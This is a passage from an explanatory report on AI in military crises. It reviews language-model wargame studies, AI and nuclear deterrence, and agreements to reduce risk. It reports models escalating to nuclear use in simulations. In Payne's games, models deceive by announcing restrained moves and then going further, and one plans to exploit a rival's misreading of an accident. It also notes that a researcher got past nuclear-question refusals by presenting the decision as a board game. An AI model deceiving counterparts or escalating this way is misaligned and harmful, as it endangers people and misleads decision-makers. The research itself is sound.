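The incidents researchers can study are not a fair sample. Leaders may send drones mainly where they expect little trouble, which would make drones look safer than they are. Lin-Greenberg replies that China flies them over disputed seas and that the United States has sent them to the Baltics. Governments can also hide the loss of a drone much more easily than the death or capture of a crew. Some hidden incidents were probably minor and others may have been close calls, so it is hard to tell whether leaving them out makes drones look safer or more dangerous than they are.

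Wargames have the opposite problem, because their designers choose the crisis. The CSIS script had the rival escalate in every round whatever the players did. The number of games that end in war is therefore almost useless for estimating how often real crises would. Players also know that nobody will die, which may make them bolder than they would be in office.

Rare disasters are especially hard to study. Suppose each serious clash involving an automated system had a 1 per cent chance of starting a war. There would still be about a 37 per cent chance of getting through 100 such clashes without a war, so a clean record would not be surprising. Researchers would need about 300 clashes without a war to rule out a 1 per cent risk with 95 per cent confidence, which would take thirty years at ten clashes a year. If the risk was 1 per cent, a war would almost certainly have broken out in that time.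 The systems would also have changed several times, much as today's drones differ from the RQ-4 that Iran shot down in 2019.

Near misses are far more common than wars and could provide some of the missing evidence, but armed forces have strong reasons to keep them secret. The public knows about the false report that sent American planes towards a Chinese ship only because people who knew about it talked to CNN.

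## What do language models do in simulated crises?

Wargames with human players are slow and expensive, so researchers rarely run enough of them to compare the results. Some researchers now use large language models, the text-generating programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, as the players. The models can play hundreds of games in a few hours. These games are useful mainly as tests of how the models behave, which matters if officials are going to ask them for advice. They are a poor guide to what a president would do in a real crisis.

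### How a simulation works

Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) set the pattern for much of this research in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*. They invented eight countries, named after colours and loosely based on real ones, and put a copy of the same model in charge of each. Each copy received a description of its country's history and aims and was told that its actions would have real consequences. A game lasted 14 turns, each representing a day. On every turn, each copy wrote its private reasoning and chose up to three actions from a menu of 27, which ranged from trade talks to a nuclear strike. It could also send messages to other countries. A separate model, GPT-3.5, then described the consequences for the copies to read before the next turn.

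Each action counted towards an escalation score. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025), which reused the design, gives the range as −2 points for a peaceful step, such as opening negotiations, to 60 for a nuclear strike. Some games began with an invasion or a cyberattack, and others with no crisis. Rivera and colleagues ran each game ten times because a model can respond differently to the same prompt.

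In "Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making", all five models tested, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, escalated to some extent, often suddenly, and most did so even when the game began peacefully. They tended to get into arms races, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. The model that escalated most was a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had not trained on human feedback, so this training probably reduces escalation.

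One weakness of the design is that GPT-3.5 was in effect the referee. Matlin (2026), in *Position*, warns that when models act as both player and referee, their wording determines both what a country attempts and what then happens in the game. For example, a referee that describes every naval exercise as a provocation could start a war between peaceful players.

### Models and people

None of this shows whether people would have behaved any better. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compares how models and 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, handled the same simulated crisis. The players advised the US president while small Chinese militia boats gathered near an American carrier group off Taiwan. They first set rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon, then planned what to do after it misfired and caused Chinese casualties. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o each simulated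 whole teams of six in 80 games.

GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did. GPT-4 did so for ten and GPT-4o for nine, so the newer models were less like people. All three were more inclined than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were more willing to let the AI weapon pick targets. *AI Arms and Influence* cites this study as finding that models were "significantly more aggressive" than people. That overstates the finding, because the models were more aggressive in some respects and less in others.

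The simulated discussions were less convincing than the decisions. The advisers hardly argued, and it made no significant difference whether the researchers described them as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths. This is a serious problem for using a model to simulate a particular foreign government, because its hawks and doves may be the main thing worth simulating.

*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2, with students in American MBA programmes. The four scenarios included a dispute over Greenland and a trade war between the United States and China. The models made the same choice as the students between 25 and 54 per cent of the time in the first round, and between 16 and 33 per cent in the second. Each choice had three to six options, so random guessing would have matched the students 17 to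 33 per cent of the time, and the models did hardly better than that in the second round. But the second round covered only 45 student decisions, and other students might have decided differently.

The models' actions, like the students', became more severe between the rounds, but the models' explanations focused on stability, coordination and reducing risk. A reader who judged the advice by its tone could easily miss how forceful the recommended action was.

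### Nuclear crises

Kenneth Payne's *AI Arms and Influence*, published in February 2026, is the study that has attracted the most attention. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led two fictional nuclear powers in 21 games, with a total of 329 turns. Each pair of models met six times, and each model also played one game against itself. On every turn, a model assessed the crisis, predicted its rival's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

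At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the kind meant for a battlefield, in 20 of the 21 games (95 per cent). In 76 per cent of games, at least one side threatened a strategic attack, the kind that destroys a country. Opponents backed off after only a quarter of the nuclear-level moves. No model chose any of the eight options that involved giving something up, which ranged from a minimal concession to surrender.

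Claude was usually honest about small moves, which built trust, and then often went further than it had announced once the stakes were nuclear. GPT-5.2's behavior changed most with the circumstances. Without a deadline, it was cautious and lost all four games it played against other models. With a deadline, it won six of its eight games and used tactical nuclear weapons in every one. But the deadlines came with different stories about what was at stake, so they may not explain the whole change.

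The 95 per cent figure also sounds worse than it is. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a critique, points out that the figure counts games rather than decisions, and that even the most aggressive model chose tactical nuclear use or worse in no more than 11 per cent of its actions. If a model had an 11 per cent chance of using a nuclear weapon on each turn, it would have an 83 per cent chance of doing so at least once in 15 turns.

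The game also included accidents. When a model chose a nuclear-level action, the software had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of replacing it with one that was one to three steps more severe. Accidents caused two of the three all-out nuclear wars, both after GPT-5.2 had chosen a less extreme action. Gemini chose the third deliberately. The opponent could see the action but not that it was an accident, and some models tried to exploit this. After one accident, Gemini reasoned that its rival now thought it was more reckless than it really was, and planned to use that impression to secure its gains. A human government could be tempted to exploit a real malfunction in the same way.

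In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked models single questions instead of running a game, and found far less nuclear use. The benchmark comes from CSIS and Scale AI, a company that also develops military AI for the US government. The August 2026 paper covers eight models and 151 scenarios written by international relations experts. The researchers varied the country and wording to make 9,514 prompts and gave each one to every model five times, producing about 380,000 answers.

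In about half the scenarios, the models had to recommend how far a nuclear-armed state should escalate. The options were to do nothing further, to threaten or use conventional force, or to threaten or use nuclear weapons. Every model recommended nuclear use in less than 2 per cent of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. Nuclear threats were much more common. Nuclear threats and use together made up 8 per cent of answers from ERNIE and 23 per cent from GLM, both Chinese models.

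Models that were restrained in one respect were not always restrained in another. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest rate of choosing not to escalate, at 58 per cent of its answers, but also the highest rate of choosing nuclear use, at 1.9 per cent. It refused to cooperate with arms control agreements 69 per cent of the time. This may be partly because the only options were "cooperate" and "do not cooperate". When the researchers added "none of the above" to a sample of the arms control questions, 14 of 24 answers were "none of the above", and all 14 proposed cooperating on conditions.

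None of these figures has a human baseline. Nobody knows how often experts would threaten nuclear force in the same scenarios, so the benchmark can show that GLM is more forceful than ERNIE but not that either is too forceful.

### One game in four languages

In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) tested nine models in August on a game in which only one side, Alpha, had nuclear weapons. Its opponent, Beta, could not retaliate. The first nine rounds were fixed, and the model advised Alpha on the tenth and last. Launching would destroy Beta and win the game at no risk. The prompt said Alpha's leaders expected to win and did not mention civilians or morality.

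Alpha was losing in one version, level in another, and so far ahead in the third that it would win without launching. Touchent ran each version 30 times per model in English, Japanese, French and Brazilian Portuguese. The table gives the percentage of runs in which the model launched although Alpha was already winning.

| Model | English | Japanese | French | Portuguese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
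| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40 | 0 | 0 | 17 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 53 | 13 | 100 | 100 |
| Gemini Flash 3 | 79 | 85 | 68 | 82 |
| GPT-5.2 | 100 | 97 | 100 | 93 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 100 | 100 | 97 | 100 |
| Qwen3-Max | 100 | 97 | 100 | 97 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 100 | 87 | 100 | 97 |

The Claude models and Gemini Pro were much more restrained in Japanese. Claude Opus never launched when it was ahead. When Alpha was losing, Claude Opus launched in 90 per cent of the English runs but only 43 per cent of the Japanese ones. The other five models launched in most or nearly all runs in every language.

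The language a model reasons in seems to matter more than the language of the question. Given the English prompt, Claude Sonnet launched 93 per cent of the time when Touchent told it to write its analysis in English, and 37 per cent of the time when told to write it in Japanese. The Japanese analyses often mentioned the moral cost or the millions who would die, although the prompt mentioned neither. Touchent suggests that Japanese writing about the atomic bomb has shaped what the models learned, which is plausible but untested.

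Switching to Japanese had no effect on five of the nine models, so it is not a reliable safeguard. Other language changes made launches more frequent. Switching Gemini Pro from English to French raised its launch rate from 53 to 100 per cent, and the seemingly harmless instruction to analyse the problem in English raised Claude Sonnet's rate from 40 to 93 per cent.

### Does the game cause the escalation?

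All three nuclear studies included GPT-5.2, but their results differed widely. In Touchent's game, it launched at least 93 per cent of the time in every version. In Payne's, it used tactical weapons under pressure but never deliberately chose all-out war. On the benchmark's escalation questions, it recommended nuclear use in under 2 per cent of its answers. Because the model was the same, much of the difference must come from what the researchers asked it to do.

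The rules of the simulations probably explain a good deal of the models' behavior. The benchmark offered nothing to win, while in Touchent's game launching was the winning move and carried no penalty. In Payne's game, the side that took the more severe action generally gained territory in proportion to the difference in severity, and a large enough lead in territory won the game. Fighting wore down both sides' forces, but the rules still created a strong incentive to go one step further than the rival.

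Dustin League and William Dawson of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory came across the same problem by accident. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (2026), they describe having AI players manage a border crisis between two nuclear powers and choose their own goals. The players avoided war, even after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. But when League and Dawson told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, its goal changed and the game turned nuclear. The researchers ran each version only a few times. Their players could also write their own moves instead of picking from a menu, so the goal may not be the only reason their results differ from Payne's.

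Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, blame models' failure to de-escalate on the texts they learn from. The classic books on nuclear strategy are mostly about threats and resolve, and governments exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it. Much less has been written about how to accept a defeat. This explanation is compatible with League and Dawson's, since a model may have learned from such books how a country with something to win is supposed to behave. League and Dawson think a few hundred runs of one model in one scenario, with and without a set goal and a menu of actions, could begin to separate the causes. These runs would cost little and should probably be done before more headlines describe AI as violent.

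Models may also treat these crises as fiction. Touchent presented the decision as a move in a board game because several models, Claude Sonnet in particular, refused to answer when asked directly about a nuclear strike. So a model that launches in 93 per cent of games might refuse a real officer who asked directly. Rivera and colleagues told their models that the consequences were real, but countries named after colours are obviously invented. Using real history can also be a problem, because models may repeat what they know instead of planning. In League and Dawson's Napoleonic games, France invaded Russia in 1812 whatever had happened before.

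Models often answer the same question differently. All five runs of an escalation prompt in the benchmark gave the same answer only 43 per cent of the time. For 24 per cent of the prompts, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. The answers also varied with the country being advised. Averaged over the eight models, nuclear options made up 31 per cent of the answers for North Korea and 10 per cent for the United States. Jensen and colleagues avoid calling this bias, because real nuclear doctrines differ.

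### Prompts for restraint

Small changes in wording can make a model more aggressive, so Elbaum and Panter, of the Council on Foreign Relations, tested whether other small changes could make one less aggressive. They reran the peaceful version of Rivera's game with a small open model, Mistral-7B. They first lowered its "temperature", a setting that controls how often a model picks less likely words. The average escalation score was 6.37 at the normal setting and 3.33 at the lowest, a fall of 48 per cent.

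Elbaum and Panter then returned to the normal temperature and changed the instructions. Adding a short summary of research on escalation made little difference. Telling the model to weigh its aims against the risk of provoking others cut the score by 28 per cent, and telling it to think about de-escalation before acting cut it by 57 per cent. The share of games with nuclear actions fell from roughly six in ten to none. They conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security work are premature.

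Ten runs of each version on one small model, Mistral-7B, are limited evidence for that conclusion. The researchers reasonably argue that the model's limited safety training made the test harder, but larger models may respond differently. Lamparth and colleagues' briefing told players to protect American lives and ships and, as a third priority, to avoid escalation. But including these priorities made GPT-3.5 more likely to fire at Chinese vessels, and made GPT-4 and GPT-4o less likely to hold fire unless fired upon.

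Lowering a model's temperature mostly makes its answers more predictable, but predictable answers can still be bad. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the most consistent answers to the benchmark's escalation questions and also recommended nuclear use most often.

Elbaum and Panter acknowledge that their game measured only whether countries avoided escalation, not whether they achieved anything else. Under that scoring, a country that surrendered on the first day would do very well. GPT-5.2's restraint in Payne's games without deadlines limited the nuclear danger, but its opponents learned they could take territory from it. A government might stop listening to an adviser that always recommends restraint, though such an adviser is better than one that always recommends a strike.

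### From games to real advice

One objection to all these studies is that no state is known to let a chatbot decide on war. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all but Israel and North Korea, have said in some form that people will stay in control of nuclear use. Scale AI's *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026) also rejects letting AI make nuclear decisions. In Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026), Payne agrees that "No one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos", but adds that models already advise human strategists and shape their discussions.

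Pentagon staff already use commercial models through GenAI.mil, though as far as anyone knows largely for paperwork. The US military was testing language models for planning as early as 2023. The National Security Institute's *Playing the Adversary* (2026) describes a wargame in November 2025 in which NATO defence attachés faced an AI-powered adversary. Elbaum and Panter give the example of a staff officer who feeds a model reports of Russian troop movements and asks for a list of ways to deter an attack. If the list includes a nuclear threat or leaves out a diplomatic offer, the general who receives it may never learn that another run would have produced a different list. Experiments on automation bias suggest that many officers would not check the model's output.

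We do not know how much a slant of this kind would change real decisions, because none of these studies gave the models' advice to human decision-makers and observed what they did with it. An experienced staff might quickly reject a reckless suggestion, but would probably be worse at noticing that an option was missing.

None of these studies covers the strongest public models as of December 2026, which were Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4. The newest models in the studies include Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The later models are much more capable, but that doesn't show whether they would be more restrained. GPT-4 was less confrontational than GPT-3.5 in the Taiwan game, yet the far more capable GPT-5.2 launched almost every time in Touchent's game.

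Older results may still matter to armed forces, because slow approval can leave them with outdated models. But a military system comes with its own instructions, documents and tools, any of which could change its advice. Jensen and colleagues therefore want each system tested separately, in the form its users will encounter. Matlin would go further and keep any wargame that relies on language models out of planning and crisis response until someone has made an auditable case for its safety.

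## Does AI make nuclear deterrence less stable?

AI could weaken nuclear deterrence by making a government fear that its weapons would not survive an attack, or wrongly believe that one has begun. Michael Horowitz's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026) describes four ways this could happen and replies to each. Horowitz, the former Pentagon official who has also studied automation bias, concedes that there is hardly any evidence yet, because armed forces have only begun to consider modern AI for their nuclear systems. The dispute is therefore mostly about how governments and officers are likely to behave.

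### Petrov and Perimeter

Automation caused nuclear scares long before machine learning. On 26 September 1983 the Soviet Union's Oko warning satellites signalled that the United States had launched several missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the lieutenant colonel on watch, had a few minutes to decide what to tell his superiors. He correctly reported a malfunction, partly because he thought a real American attack would involve far more missiles. The satellites had registered sunlight reflected from clouds as missile exhaust. Horowitz thinks nuclear war could easily have followed if Petrov had trusted the warning, although Petrov's superiors would still have had to order a strike.

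The Soviet Union also automated part of its response, with a system called Perimeter or "Dead Hand". According to most accounts, if Perimeter detected a nuclear attack, it would try to contact the General Staff. If nobody answered, it would pass launch authority to lower-ranking officers and fire rockets that broadcast the launch order. Experts disagree about exactly how it worked and whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it.

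Perimeter could have started a war by accident if it had mistaken a broken communications link for the death of the Soviet leadership. But it also gave Soviet leaders a reason to wait when an alarm looked doubtful instead of deciding hastily, because retaliation would follow even if they were killed.

Machine learning adds new difficulties to early warning. A model learns to recognise something from examples, and there are no recordings of a large nuclear attack. Developers would have to train it partly on simulated attacks, which contain only the clouds, decoys and faults their designers thought to include. An enemy might also find a way to fool the model. A watch officer in Petrov's position might trust the software too much to overrule it, or there might be no officer in that position if the armed forces had cut the number of people on watch.

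Horowitz replies that armed forces want their systems to work and that they test them heavily. Good software might also detect a launch sooner, giving leaders more time to think. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* also lists better early warning as a stabilising use of AI.

Better warning software can still lead to more false reports reaching leaders if operators trust it too much. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that an old system gives one false alarm a year, and its wary operators pass on one in a hundred of them as genuine. Leaders then receive a false report about once a century. A new system gives only one false alarm a decade, but its operators trust it more and pass on one in five. Leaders now receive a false report about every fifty years, twice as often as before, even though the software gives a tenth as many false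 alarms.

### Finding missiles and submarines

The locations of missile silos are known, so a state's ability to retaliate often depends on submarines and truck-mounted missiles. AI could help an enemy find both. Software could combine satellite and drone images to track the trucks, and analyse data from seabed sensors to detect submarines in narrow passages, such as the waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025), Jack Shanahan, a retired general who was the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, considers this one of the most destabilising possibilities.

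Horowitz's main reply is that an attacker who finds a mobile launcher may still fail to destroy it. Suppose a satellite photographs a missile truck, and it takes 32 minutes for software to recognise the truck, an officer to approve a strike and a missile to reach the spot. At 40 kilometres an hour, the truck could by then be anywhere within 21 kilometres, an area of about 1,400 square kilometres. If a warhead can wreck a truck within three kilometres, the attacker would need about fifty warheads to cover that area. Roads would narrow the search, but the attacker would still do much better to track the truck continuously and redirect the missile in flight.

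As Fearon pointed out, the attacker would also have to destroy everything at about the same time. If an attacker has a 95 per cent chance of destroying each of 100 launchers, and each attempt succeeds or fails independently, the chance of destroying them all is less than 1 per cent.

Submarines are harder still to track. An underwater drone has to be quiet, carry its own power and report what it finds, even though radio waves barely travel through seawater. Horowitz adds that monitoring even the British and Chinese submarines, which have to pass through known chokepoints, would take a huge number of sensors, and better batteries and smaller electronics as well as better AI.

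In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026), Govind Pimpale of the Foundation for American Innovation takes the opposite view. He argues that a disarming strike has always been physically possible but too expensive, and that AI could cut the cost of military hardware tenfold by the mid-2030s. A country with a big lead in AI could then afford radar satellites that detect the wakes of submarines, lasers that find them up to 200 metres down in clear weather, and underwater drones that follow them. Tens of thousands of interceptors in space would shoot down any missiles that survived the strike.

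The cost of interceptors matters because a threatened state can usually respond by building more missiles. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, that state can add missiles more cheaply than its rival can stop them. If AI reduced the price of the interceptor to $100,000, the rival would have the cost advantage.

Pimpale's figures make a tenfold saving look difficult. They come from two American rocket companies, which spent 28 to 48 per cent of their money on research and development and another 21 to 22 per cent on administration and sales. Even if AI did all of that work for free, costs would still be a third to a half of their current level. To reach a tenfold cut, the companies would also have to make and launch their rockets for 70 to 80 per cent less. Pimpale points out that much of the price of parts covers designing and testing them, so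 large savings on parts are possible. The argument also depends on the rival's costs staying the same, though a rival that can build nuclear submarines will presumably have some AI too.

Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment said in a November 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours that AI probably wouldn't end nuclear deterrence but could still lead to arms races, riskier nuclear postures and dangerously short response times. This middle position seems the most plausible of the three views. A government that merely suspects its submarines are visible may build more warheads or prepare to launch sooner, and Pimpale expects such reactions to begin well before anyone finishes the satellites.

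### Nuclear weapons without crews

Another worry is that leaders will trust AI enough to put nuclear weapons on uncrewed vehicles. In 2018 President Putin announced that Russia was developing an uncrewed underwater vehicle, called Poseidon, with a very large nuclear warhead. It is closer to a torpedo than a submarine, and in theory it could wait near an enemy's coast for years. Horowitz notes that outsiders have disputed whether it exists and how close it is to deployment. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) lists nuclear-armed underwater drones among the weapons Russia is developing to get round missile defences.

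Such a vehicle would have no crew to notice that something had gone wrong. NTI's *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence* calls fully autonomous nuclear weapons highly risky because the technology at the time struggled to identify objects reliably, navigate without GPS and resist cyberattacks. The technology has improved since then, but an enemy would still try to defeat it.

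Horowitz thinks uncrewed vehicles could sometimes make deterrence more stable. A country with only a few nuclear weapons might feel safer if some could stay at sea or in the air for months, and so feel less pressure to use them early. He also expects most governments to reject any vehicle that weakens their control. For example, the US Air Force chose to keep a crew in its new B-21 bomber, and the general in charge said in 2016 that he liked having "the man in the loop".

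Communication is a serious problem for the argument that uncrewed submarines could stabilise deterrence. Seawater hides a submarine from drones, but it also makes it hard for a government to reach its own vessel. If a crewed submarine loses contact, its officers can consider what the silence means. An uncrewed one must either do nothing, which makes it less useful for retaliation, or follow rules written months earlier.

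### Faster conventional war

AI might also endanger deterrence even if it is never used in nuclear weapons systems. If it makes conventional war much faster, leaders may fear that they will lose or be killed before they can decide how to respond. They could adopt launch on warning, which means firing when sensors report incoming missiles, before any have landed. Or they could authorize officers in advance to launch without a further order. People in a hurry also tend to rely on intuition rather than careful reasoning, which makes them more likely to defer to a machine.

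Horowitz answers that nuclear planners already expect their forces to be losing and short of time, since that is when a state is most likely to consider nuclear weapons. This is probably his weakest reply, because a plan for a ten-minute decision doesn't help much if the decision now has to take three minutes. He also concedes that the argument gets more complicated where nuclear and conventional forces share command systems. Kimball (2026), in *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*, reports that the Pentagon plans to integrate the two. An attack on the shared network could then look like an attack on the nuclear arsenal.

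### Overconfidence, undertrust and calibration

Horowitz believes the optimists and the pessimists could both be right, at different times. He describes three stages in how people come to trust a new technology.

In the first period, that of automation bias, people expect more of AI than it can do. Horowitz considers this period the most dangerous for nuclear stability. An early-warning crew might accept a false alarm, or a government might gamble in a crisis because it overrates its ability to track enemy missiles.

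Disappointments and accidents then reduce trust while the technology keeps improving, until people trust it less than they should. Horowitz gives the example of Union generals in the American Civil War, who preferred familiar muzzle-loading rifles to better breech-loaders. The nuclear equivalent would be an officer who ignores good software that has correctly identified an alarm as false.

In the last stage, calibration, people use experience to adjust their trust to match what the technology can do. Training can speed this up. Horowitz adds that slightly too much distrust may be useful in early warning, because it guards against automation bias.

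The model explains how the same software could be dangerous in one decade and helpful in the next, but it is hard to use for prediction. Horowitz calls his graph of the stages notional, and it gives no way to tell which stage a particular air force has reached. Calibration may also be unusually difficult in nuclear work, because people learn how far to trust a machine by seeing when it is right or wrong. Warning crews see plenty of test launches and conventional missiles, which show whether the software can recognise a rocket, but they have never seen it correctly report a nuclear attack. Each major update could send crews back towards the first stage.

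### Which countries would take the risk?

Horowitz's central claim is that a state's confidence in its second strike will decide how much risk it takes with AI. A government that is sure it can retaliate gains little from faster or more automatic systems and has a lot to lose if they fail. A government that fears losing its weapons or leaders in the first hour may think an unreliable automatic system is better than none.

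He adds two other influences. States that expect to lose a conventional war may depend more on nuclear weapons, and autocrats may like automation because they don't trust their own soldiers to obey. The table shows what all this implies for five countries.

| Country | What the claim implies | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Keeps people in charge of warning and launch, because it trusts its submarines | It automates launch, or removes human checks on warnings, while still confident |
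| Russia | More interested in automation than its large arsenal alone would suggest, because it fears conventional defeat | It gives up such systems while that fear is growing |
| China | Takes fewer risks as its arsenal grows and becomes harder to destroy | It automates more as it becomes more secure |
| Pakistan | Feels tempted by automation, because it sees itself as vulnerable | It keeps strict human checks even as it feels more threatened |
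| North Korea | Feels the strongest temptation, with a small arsenal and an autocrat who fears a strike on himself | It has the technology and still refuses to use it |

North Korea fits best so far, because a law it adopted in 2022 calls for an automatic and immediate nuclear strike if an attack endangers its command system. However, "automatic" may mean that officers have standing orders to launch, rather than that a machine would do it. Pakistan and North Korea may also lack the satellites and data that automated warning needs, so if they haven't adopted it, the reason may be that they can't rather than that they chose not to.

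Russia is harder to explain. It has submarines, mobile missiles and one of the two largest arsenals in the world, so it should be among the states most confident in their second strike, yet it has produced both Perimeter and Poseidon. Horowitz attributes this to Russia's conventional weakness. That explanation is reasonable, but it means that confidence in a second strike isn't enough by itself to predict what a country will do. In his discussion of uncrewed weapons, he calls the Russian case "admittedly a large caveat".

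China could become more cautious or less. Schwartz and Horowitz expect its arsenal to grow from roughly 600 warheads to about 1,500 by 2035, which should make it more secure and therefore more cautious. But American progress in tracking launchers or in missile defence could offset that sense of security, and China's leaders, as autocrats, have reason to want fewer people between their orders and a launch.

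Horowitz's own work with Joshua Schwartz poses the most serious problem for the claim. Their experiment gave British members of parliament a scenario in which Russia had invaded Estonia and was threatening any NATO country that came to help. It found that automation can make a nuclear threat more effective. Automating for that purpose has nothing to do with fear for a second strike. The motive may be strongest when both sides can certainly retaliate, because ordinary nuclear threats are least believable then. A secure state that wants to change borders might therefore take more risks with AI than an insecure one that only wants to survive.

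American behaviour is also less clear-cut than the table suggests. General Richard Correll, head of US Strategic Command, which runs the country's nuclear forces, said in 2026 that the first nation to harness AI fully and responsibly would gain a "profound, possibly existential advantage", according to GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander*. He listed uses including sensing, planning, and command and control. Horowitz could still be right, because the prediction is that there will be fewer dangerous uses of AI, not less AI overall. But the prediction needs a definition of "dangerous" that doesn't depend on how things turn out.

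### What is publicly known in 2026

The United States has used automation in nuclear warning since the 1950s. Hays (2026), in *On the Precipice*, describes early computers that processed radar data to track bombers, and satellites that by the 1970s could automatically detect the heat of a missile launch. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, writes that today's warning systems are still semi-automated.

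There is much less evidence of modern AI in these systems. In September 2025, Shanahan saw no sign that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its nuclear command systems or formal decision procedures, although he expected it to enter neighbouring systems. Hays wrote in January 2026 that the United States had made no explicit policy decision to use AI at the critical points of nuclear command. In June 2026, Scharre and Depp wrote in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* that the Pentagon was adopting AI to protect nuclear command networks from hackers, but that nuclear uses were "clearly taking a back seat" to planning, intelligence and office work.

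Strategic Command sounds more enthusiastic about AI. Kimball quotes Correll's statement to Congress in March that AI and machine learning are "now integral to USSTRATCOM's mission" because they help analyse large streams of data. The two accounts are compatible if the command mostly uses AI to prepare intelligence and plans rather than to run warning and launch systems. Outsiders can't check the boundary between these uses, and the US Air Force alone has more than 100 nuclear command systems.

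Governments have been clearer about launch decisions. In reports for a 2026 review of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, Russia said that human judgment plays a decisive role in its nuclear forces, and the United States promised to keep a person in the loop. China joined the United States in a similar statement in 2024. An American law for fiscal year 2025 states, as a matter of policy, that AI should not compromise the need for human action in carrying out a president's nuclear decision. This policy statement is weaker than the ban a Senate committee proposed in 2026.

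### Who controls the information?

A promise that a person will decide whether to launch nuclear weapons does little to control what information that person receives. Suppose Northland's president has ten minutes to respond to a warning of missiles from Southland. One program has combined the satellite and radar signals, another has summarised what Southland's leaders seem to want, and a third has ranked the possible responses. Northland has kept its promise because the president makes the decision, but software has shaped almost everything the president bases it on.

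Shanahan worries most about AI influencing decisions without anyone noticing. An analyst might use a chatbot to help write a report about troop movements, a planner might rely on the report, and the planner's conclusion might reach the president with no mention of AI. War on the Rocks similarly warns that stopping a machine from taking control of nuclear weapons does little to prevent an unintended launch.

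Combining data can also weaken an old safeguard. The United States confirms a warning with independent sensors, such as a satellite that detects heat and a radar that detects objects. If each has a one in a thousand chance of a false alarm on a given day, and their errors are unrelated, both will give false alarms on the same day only once in a million days on average. But if one AI model interprets both sets of signals, a single flaw in the model could produce both false alarms. The president would then hear that two sensors agreed, even though both warnings depended on the same model.

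The American commitment goes further than most because it covers "informing" the president's decision as well as executing it. But an officer who forwards the software's assessment without checking it might still satisfy that wording. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that human launch authority will be meaningful only if governments turn the principle into operational safeguards.

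Kimball, who directs the association, suggests that warning software should have no physical connection to launch systems and that AI should not choose nuclear targets, either in advance or during a war. Herbert Lin's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) proposes keeping human judgment in critical decisions and using AI for jobs such as planning and predicting when equipment needs maintenance. Lin and Kimball may disagree about planning, since a war plan includes a list of targets.

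Shanahan wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options. This is sensible and would take little effort, but a president with ten minutes to decide can't do much with the knowledge that a model helped write the briefing. Someone has to find out beforehand which assessments depend on the same model, and keep at least one source of warning that doesn't depend on it.

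## Which international agreements could reduce the danger?

Northland can keep one source of warning independent of its AI on its own. But it needs Southland's help to understand what Southland's drones are doing, or to get a truthful answer when one of them fires. Agreements between states can provide some of that help, though no single agreement suits every danger.

| Problem | Tool that might help | What it leaves unsolved |
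|---|---|---|
| A drone fires and nobody knows why | Rules for encounters, and a hotline | The owner may lie |
| A rival mistakes training for an attack | Advance notice of exercises | An exercise can hide a real attack |
| Armed drones meet in a disputed area | Zones that autonomous systems may not enter | Staying out can look like giving up a claim |
| Software starts a nuclear strike | A promise that people will control launches | Software can still mislead those people |
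| Weapons kill people without enough human control | A treaty with bans and limits | States that want the weapons may not join |
| An analyst believes a false report written with AI | Mostly national rules on checking sources | Few people call a rival to check a report they already believe |

### The 1972 agreement

Most of these tools are confidence-building measures. CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021) divides such measures into four types: sharing information, admitting inspectors or observers, "rules of the road" for military operations, and limits on how forces prepare and operate. Arms control, by contrast, requires states to give up a weapon or some use of it.

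The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a hotline in June 1963, less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis. It proved useful in June 1967, when Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the USS *Liberty*, during their war with Egypt, Syria and Jordan. American carrier aircraft set off towards the ship, and Washington used the hotline to tell Moscow that they were only going to investigate. Any Soviet forces that saw the aircraft could not have told their purpose just by watching them.

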